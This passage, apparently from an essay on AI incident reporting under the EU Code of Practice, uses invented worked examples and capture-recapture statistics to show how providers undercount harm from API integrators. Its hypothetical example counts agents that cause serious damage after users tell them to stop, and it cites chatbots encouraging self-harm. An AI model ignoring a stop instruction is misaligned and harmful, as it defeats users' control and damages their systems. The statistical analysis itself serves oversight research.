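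Under Measure 4.1, the signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. These uncertainties include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a provider expected ten incidents in a year and later learned of thirty, it should leave a wider margin next time. But a provider that hears little from integrators will rarely discover such a mistake, so its past estimates will look more accurate than they were.

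The signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must also list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification for accepting the risk. Measure 7.6 requires an update if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in how other software uses the model. If a provider promises to reconsider after ten known incidents, harm in its own app could trigger an update quickly, while much more harm in integrators' products might never trigger one because the provider might not learn of it.

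Incidents don't always change what companies write about risk. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,049 incidents involving a type of risk that the company had not previously disclosed to investors. Companies had disclosed that risk by their next filing in only 99 cases (9%). Securities filings cover risks that matter to investors, so this is only weak evidence about Model Reports, which concern harm to the public.

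### Three unknowns behind one count

The number of incidents that a provider can expect to find in the record for one channel is:

recorded incidents = true rate × exposure × ascertainment probability

The true rate is the number of incidents per session, exposure is the number of sessions, and the ascertainment probability is the chance that an incident enters the record with the model correctly named. A provider may know roughly how many sessions there were, but it observes only the product of the other two factors. Suppose 40 million API sessions produced four recorded incidents. All of these explanations fit:

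| True incidents per million sessions | Share recorded | Actual incidents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 5% | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 1% | 400 | 4 |

The first row describes a very safe channel, and the last describes one a hundred times as dangerous. Counting the four incidents more precisely wouldn't help to choose between them.

A share as low as 5% is possible because an incident has to get through several steps to enter the record. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar series of filters and point out that the biases at each stage multiply. If an incident has an 87% chance of passing each of the five steps from harm to record, about half of all incidents get through (0.87^5 is 0.50), but at 55% per step only 5% do. A moderate disadvantage at every step can therefore make harm in one channel ten times less likely to enter the record.

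### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider wants to know how often agents running on its model cause serious damage after a user has told them to stop. In one year, its own products and its API have these results:

| | First-party products | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 60 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| True incidents per million sessions | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
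| Actual incidents | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Share recorded | 50% | 5% | 24% |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Recorded incidents per million sessions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

First-party products account for 88% of the recorded incidents but only 43% of the actual ones. Dividing the 34 recorded incidents by the 100 million sessions gives an estimate of 0.34 incidents per million, about a quarter of the true rate of 1.4.

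The comparison between channels is even less accurate. In the record, first-party products appear five times as dangerous per session as the API, when they are half as dangerous. The provider might then spend most of its safety budget on first-party products, which need it less.

If the provider knew what share of incidents entered the record, it could correct the count by dividing by that share. Thirty divided by 0.5 gives the 60 first-party incidents, and four divided by 0.05 gives the 80 in the API. In practice it would have to estimate the shares. Suppose it is confident about its own products but can say only that somewhere between 2% and 10% of API incidents enter the record:

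| Assumed share of API incidents recorded | Corrected API incidents | Corrected total | First-party share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 260 | 23% |
| 5% | 80 | 140 | 43% |
| 10% | 40 | 100 | 60% |

The provider can conclude from this range that there were at least 100 incidents, roughly three times as many as the record contains, and that the API is at least as dangerous per session as the provider's own products. It can't tell which channel has more incidents. If it used the raw count of 34 in its risk assessment, its safety margin would have to allow for nearly eight times as many incidents to cover the worst case in the table.

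Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the provider knew that the share was exactly 5%, four recorded incidents would be compatible with about 22 to 205 actual ones, at 95% confidence. The correction also magnifies errors in the record, because it counts each recorded API incident as twenty. If one of the four was attributed to the wrong company's model, as happened in some press coverage of the Kumma bear, the corrected total would be too high by 20.

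A provider could avoid guessing the API share by assuming that the API has the same true rate as its own products. In the example, this gives 40 API incidents and a total of 100, which is still too low but much closer to 140 than the raw count is.

Mengesha and colleagues did something similar for self-harm. They took OpenAI's figures on how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and how often the model answers badly, and applied them to American users of all the main chatbots. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations in 2025. Even by their highest count, the matching entries in the AI Incident Database covered less than 3% of those conversations.

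The estimate of 4 million is probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad answers in especially challenging conversations. It also assumes that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT, which the researchers acknowledge may hide differences, for example on platforms where teenagers talk to AI characters. Applying the same figures to integrators' products would be even riskier, since a shop's bot and a companion app may differ from ChatGPT in opposite directions.

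### What an empty record rules out

An integrator's product may have no recorded incidents. Statisticians use the rule of three in such cases. If an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, because when the expected number of events is three, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

Suppose a product has had 10 million sessions without a recorded incident. If every incident is recorded, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per million sessions. But if only 5% of incidents are recorded, those sessions provide as much information as 500,000 fully observed ones, and the upper bound rises to 6 per million. Lowering it to 0.3 again would take 200 million sessions without a recorded incident.

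Harm can easily occur without appearing in the provider's record. At the API's true rate in the worked example, 10 million sessions would produce about 20 incidents. The provider would hear about one of them on average, and 37% of the time it would hear about none.

The upper bound shows only how much danger the lack of reports can rule out. If a product's incidents have no way of reaching the provider, the lack of reports rules out nothing. An integrator might object that this treats its product as dangerous just because nobody is watching it, but the bound isn't an estimate of how dangerous the product is. The product may be safe, and testing it or reviewing its safeguards could provide evidence of that.

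The rule also assumes that incidents are independent. If a single faulty software update could cause hundreds of incidents in one afternoon, a year without any is less reassuring than the rule suggests.

### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching another batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease their records miss.

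For AI incidents, the two catches could be a provider's internal list and a public database. Suppose the provider's list has 30 incidents, the database has 20, and five are on both. The provider knew about five of the database's 20 incidents, or 25%. If it knows about 25% of all incidents, the total is 120, because 30 is 25% of 120. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap (30 × 20 / 5).

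The result can be biased when the numbers are small, so researchers often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end: (31 × 21 / 6) − 1 = 107.5. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of how completely two sources recorded cases of that disease, includes a formula for a 95% confidence interval, which gives a range of about 46 to 169 here. The two lists already contain 45 different incidents, so the true total could be barely higher than the known one or nearly four times as high.

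The method also requires some assumptions, and *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four: the population is clearly defined, researchers can match cases reliably, neither list depends on the other, and every case has the same chance of being on a given list.

Matching incidents between a database and a provider's files is already hard, because a database entry may list only a shop while the provider's file lists only the software company that built the shop's bot. If researchers failed to match two of the five incidents that appear in both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would rise from 120 to 200.

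The Code makes independence unlikely, because Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review media reports and incident databases. This helps them find incidents but makes it harder to estimate how many are still missing. Suppose the provider reads the database and adds five incidents it didn't know about. Its list grows to 35 and the overlap to ten, so the estimate falls to 35 × 20 / 10 = 70. If it adds all 15 that it was missing, its list grows to 45 and the overlap to 20, so the estimate falls to 45. That implies no incidents are missing from both lists, although the actual number of incidents hasn't changed.

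*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in hospital records. The doctors who record a diagnosis there often also notify the other registers, so a case on one list is more likely to be on the others, and the estimated total is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, which lets researchers check for some kinds of dependence between them, but only one of the studies it covered did so.

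A provider could reduce the problem by recording how it first learned of each incident and leaving out those it found in the press. But if a newspaper reports an incident before the provider's investigators find it, nobody will know whether they would have found it anyway. Leaving out such incidents could make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Combining the two channels causes another error, even if neither list copies from the other. Return to the 60 first-party and 80 API incidents, and suppose the public database independently finds 40% of the first-party incidents and 5% of the API ones:

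| | First-party products | API | Both channels combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| On the provider's list | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| In the database | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Expected on both lists | 12 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| Lincoln–Petersen estimate | 60 | Usually impossible | 78 |

The combined estimate is barely more than half the true total. Nearly all the overlap comes from first-party incidents, which are easy to find, and this makes both lists look more complete than they are. Estimating each channel separately works well for first-party products, where the provider needs the estimate least. For the API, the lists usually won't overlap at all, so the basic formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version still gives an estimate, but it is only 24, compared with 80 actual incidents.

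Better statistical models can correct for some of this. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* (Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues, 2016) tested five methods on simulated outbreaks of 5,000 cases. Three surveillance systems detected the cases, sometimes referring them to one another or detecting older people more often. No method was accurate in every scenario, but in the most complicated one, methods that allowed for earlier detections came within 20–30% of the true total. The researchers encourage epidemiologists to use capture–recapture if they first investigate how their sources depend on each other. AI incident lists are much shorter and harder to match, and nobody has studied their connections as closely, so similar accuracy seems unlikely for now.

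### Errors that a multiplier can't correct

Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the share that gets recorded gives the right total only if the recorded incidents resemble the missing ones. The provider's own apps don't disconnect anyone's electricity or speak through a teddy bear, so its record may contain no examples of what goes wrong in such products, and dividing zero by any share still gives zero. A provider that develops its risk scenarios from past incidents could therefore leave out a whole type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues add that neither providers nor deployers may be able to detect some diffuse harms, which come to light only if the people affected report them.

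Severe incidents may also be easier to detect than mild ones. Suppose eight of the 80 API incidents were severe and 72 were mild, and the record contains two of each. If the provider multiplies both counts by 20, it gets the right total of 80 but estimates 40 severe incidents, five times the true number. It could instead underestimate severe incidents if companies settle the worst cases confidentially and complain openly about minor ones.

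Reporting rules can strengthen this effect. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) recommends that governments initially require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave milder ones to voluntary reporting. This would keep the burden on companies manageable, but the average recorded incident would probably become more severe even if the models had not changed. Analysts would therefore need a separate correction for each level of severity.

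The share of incidents recorded can also change over time. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), which used 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, notes that common corrections for underreporting assume a constant reporting probability. Suppose API incidents rose from 80 one year to 160 the next, while a change in retention terms cut the share recorded from 5% to 2.5%. The record would contain four incidents in each year and show no increase.

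Safety improvements can also make the record misleading, because providers tend to fix the problems they know about. If the provider in the worked example studied its first-party incidents and halved their rate, the record would fall from 34 incidents to 19, a drop of 44%. The actual number would fall from 140 to 110, a drop of 21%, which is about half the percentage drop in the record.

Some fixes, such as training the model to stop when told, would also help integrators' users. Others, such as a warning based on a user's conversations over several days, rely on the provider's own app. Integrators may also keep using an older model. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable answers in about 60% of conversations about suicide or self-harm until July 2025, and about 8% from October. Those percentages come from the same challenging conversations as before,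 but the improvement was large, and a companion app that stayed on the old model would not have benefited.

### When the skew matters little

For some decisions, the raw count is enough. Suppose the provider has promised to reconsider its safeguards if incidents exceed 0.4 per million sessions in any channel. Its own products have 0.5 recorded incidents per million, so it has to reconsider them whatever the API's true rate is. If the recorded incidents are genuine, counting missing ones would only raise the rate. A recorded rate below the threshold is much less useful, because missing incidents could put the true rate above it.

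The skew also matters less for harms that a provider can recognise from the text, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because detection rates should be similar wherever the provider can run the same filters. But the filters count attempts to get dangerous help, and those counts are weak evidence of how many people went on to make a weapon.

Some disasters are too large to miss. If an agent shut down a region's electricity supply, engineers and police would investigate, whichever company had built the agent. They might take weeks to identify the model, but its provider would probably learn of the incident eventually. Small harms can go unnoticed even when they add up to a large total. Ten thousand people injured through a thousand different products could attract less attention than fifty injured in one place.

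Incidents contribute little to assessments of the rarest and gravest risks. Under Measure 4.1, signatories should define risk levels mainly by what a model can do, which they can test before release. For example, a provider can test whether its model gives useful instructions for a biological attack. Incident counts matter more for harms that depend on how people and software use the model, such as agents accidentally damaging systems, because laboratory tests reproduce those conditions less well.

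### Measuring the missing share

A provider could measure incidents in products built on its API, rather than guess at them, by auditing a random sample of its integrators. Auditors would look for incidents in each integrator's complaints, refunds and error logs. Choosing only integrators that volunteered, or that already had bad publicity, would give a misleading result.

Epidemiologists call a random sample like this an "anchor stream". It solves the independence problem in capture–recapture, because whether an integrator is in the sample doesn't depend on whether its incidents are already known. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) advises drawing the sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected can't influence who comes forward. A provider should likewise choose which integrators to audit only after the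 reporting period ends, because those expecting an audit might otherwise report more than the rest.

In the worked example, suppose the API's 40 million sessions came from 2,000 similar integrators. Auditing 500 of them might uncover 20 incidents, only one of which the provider already knew about. That implies about 80 incidents among all 2,000, with a 95% range of very roughly 50 to 125. Since the record contains four incidents, the share recorded would be between 3% and 8%, which is usefully narrower than 2% to 10%. Auditing only 50 integrators would probably uncover about two incidents, too few to narrow the range.

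Five hundred audits would be expensive, and many integrators would resist giving their supplier access to customers' complaints. They would accept this more easily if an independent auditor passed on only totals. The provider could also audit a larger share of the integrators whose products seem risky and adjust the results for the different chances of selection. According to *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), even a small random sample added to existing surveillance can give much more precise results than ordinary capture–recapture. But auditors can't find harms that the integrator never learned about. If the woman poisoned by the shop's advice never complained, the shop's files would have no record of her injury.

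Planted test cases measure a different part of the chain. A tester could send harmless but realistic complaints to integrators and count how many reach the provider's incident team. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) applies a similar idea to road accident data. It describes relabelling up to 75% of confirmed collisions with animals as other kinds of accident, then checking whether a statistical method could estimate how many had been relabelled. The researchers knew the true number because they had relabelled the collisions themselves, and planted complaints are useful for the same reason.

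The sample again has to be fairly large. If two of 40 planted complaints arrived, the best estimate would be 5%, but the 95% range would run from 0.6% to 17%. If 20 of 400 arrived, the range would narrow to between 3% and 8%. Fake complaints also waste support staff's time and could delay a reply to someone who is really injured, so the tester should get the integrator's management to agree beforehand, while keeping the dates secret from support staff. The integrators that agree may have unusually good complaint systems, which would make the results too optimistic.

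Surveys of end users could cover the steps before anyone complains, and Measure 3.1 lists surveys among the ways to gather information about systemic risks. But they are a poor way to count rare injuries. If two sessions per million cause an injury and the average person has 100 sessions a year, a survey of 10,000 people would find about two victims. If one respondent in a thousand wrongly blamed a chatbot for an injury, that would add ten false cases.

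Starting with people known to have been hurt would be more efficient. A poisons helpline could ask callers whether they had followed a chatbot's advice, which product they had used and whether they had complained to anyone. Most callers couldn't name the model behind a shop's bot, but their answers would show how many injured people contact the company responsible.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses | Main difficulty |
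|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of randomly chosen integrators | Incidents that integrators know about but the provider doesn't | Injuries that nobody reported to the integrator | Cost and access to confidential files |
| Planted complaints | The share of complaints that reach the provider | Whether real victims complain | Burden on staff, and integrators that refuse |
| Surveys of users or injured people | Whether people connect an injury with a chatbot and complain | What happens to the complaint, and often which model was involved | Rare injuries and mistaken memories |

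The last two methods work well together. If interviews showed that 20% of people injured through integrators' products complain, and planted tests showed that 25% of complaints reach the provider, then about 5% of injuries would reach the provider through complaints. A provider that had heard of four injuries this way would estimate 80 in total. It might learn of a few others through the press or its own filters. Both percentages would have to come from similar products, since people may complain more readily to a bank than to a shop, and banks may handle complaints better. If either percentage were really half as large, the estimate should be 160.
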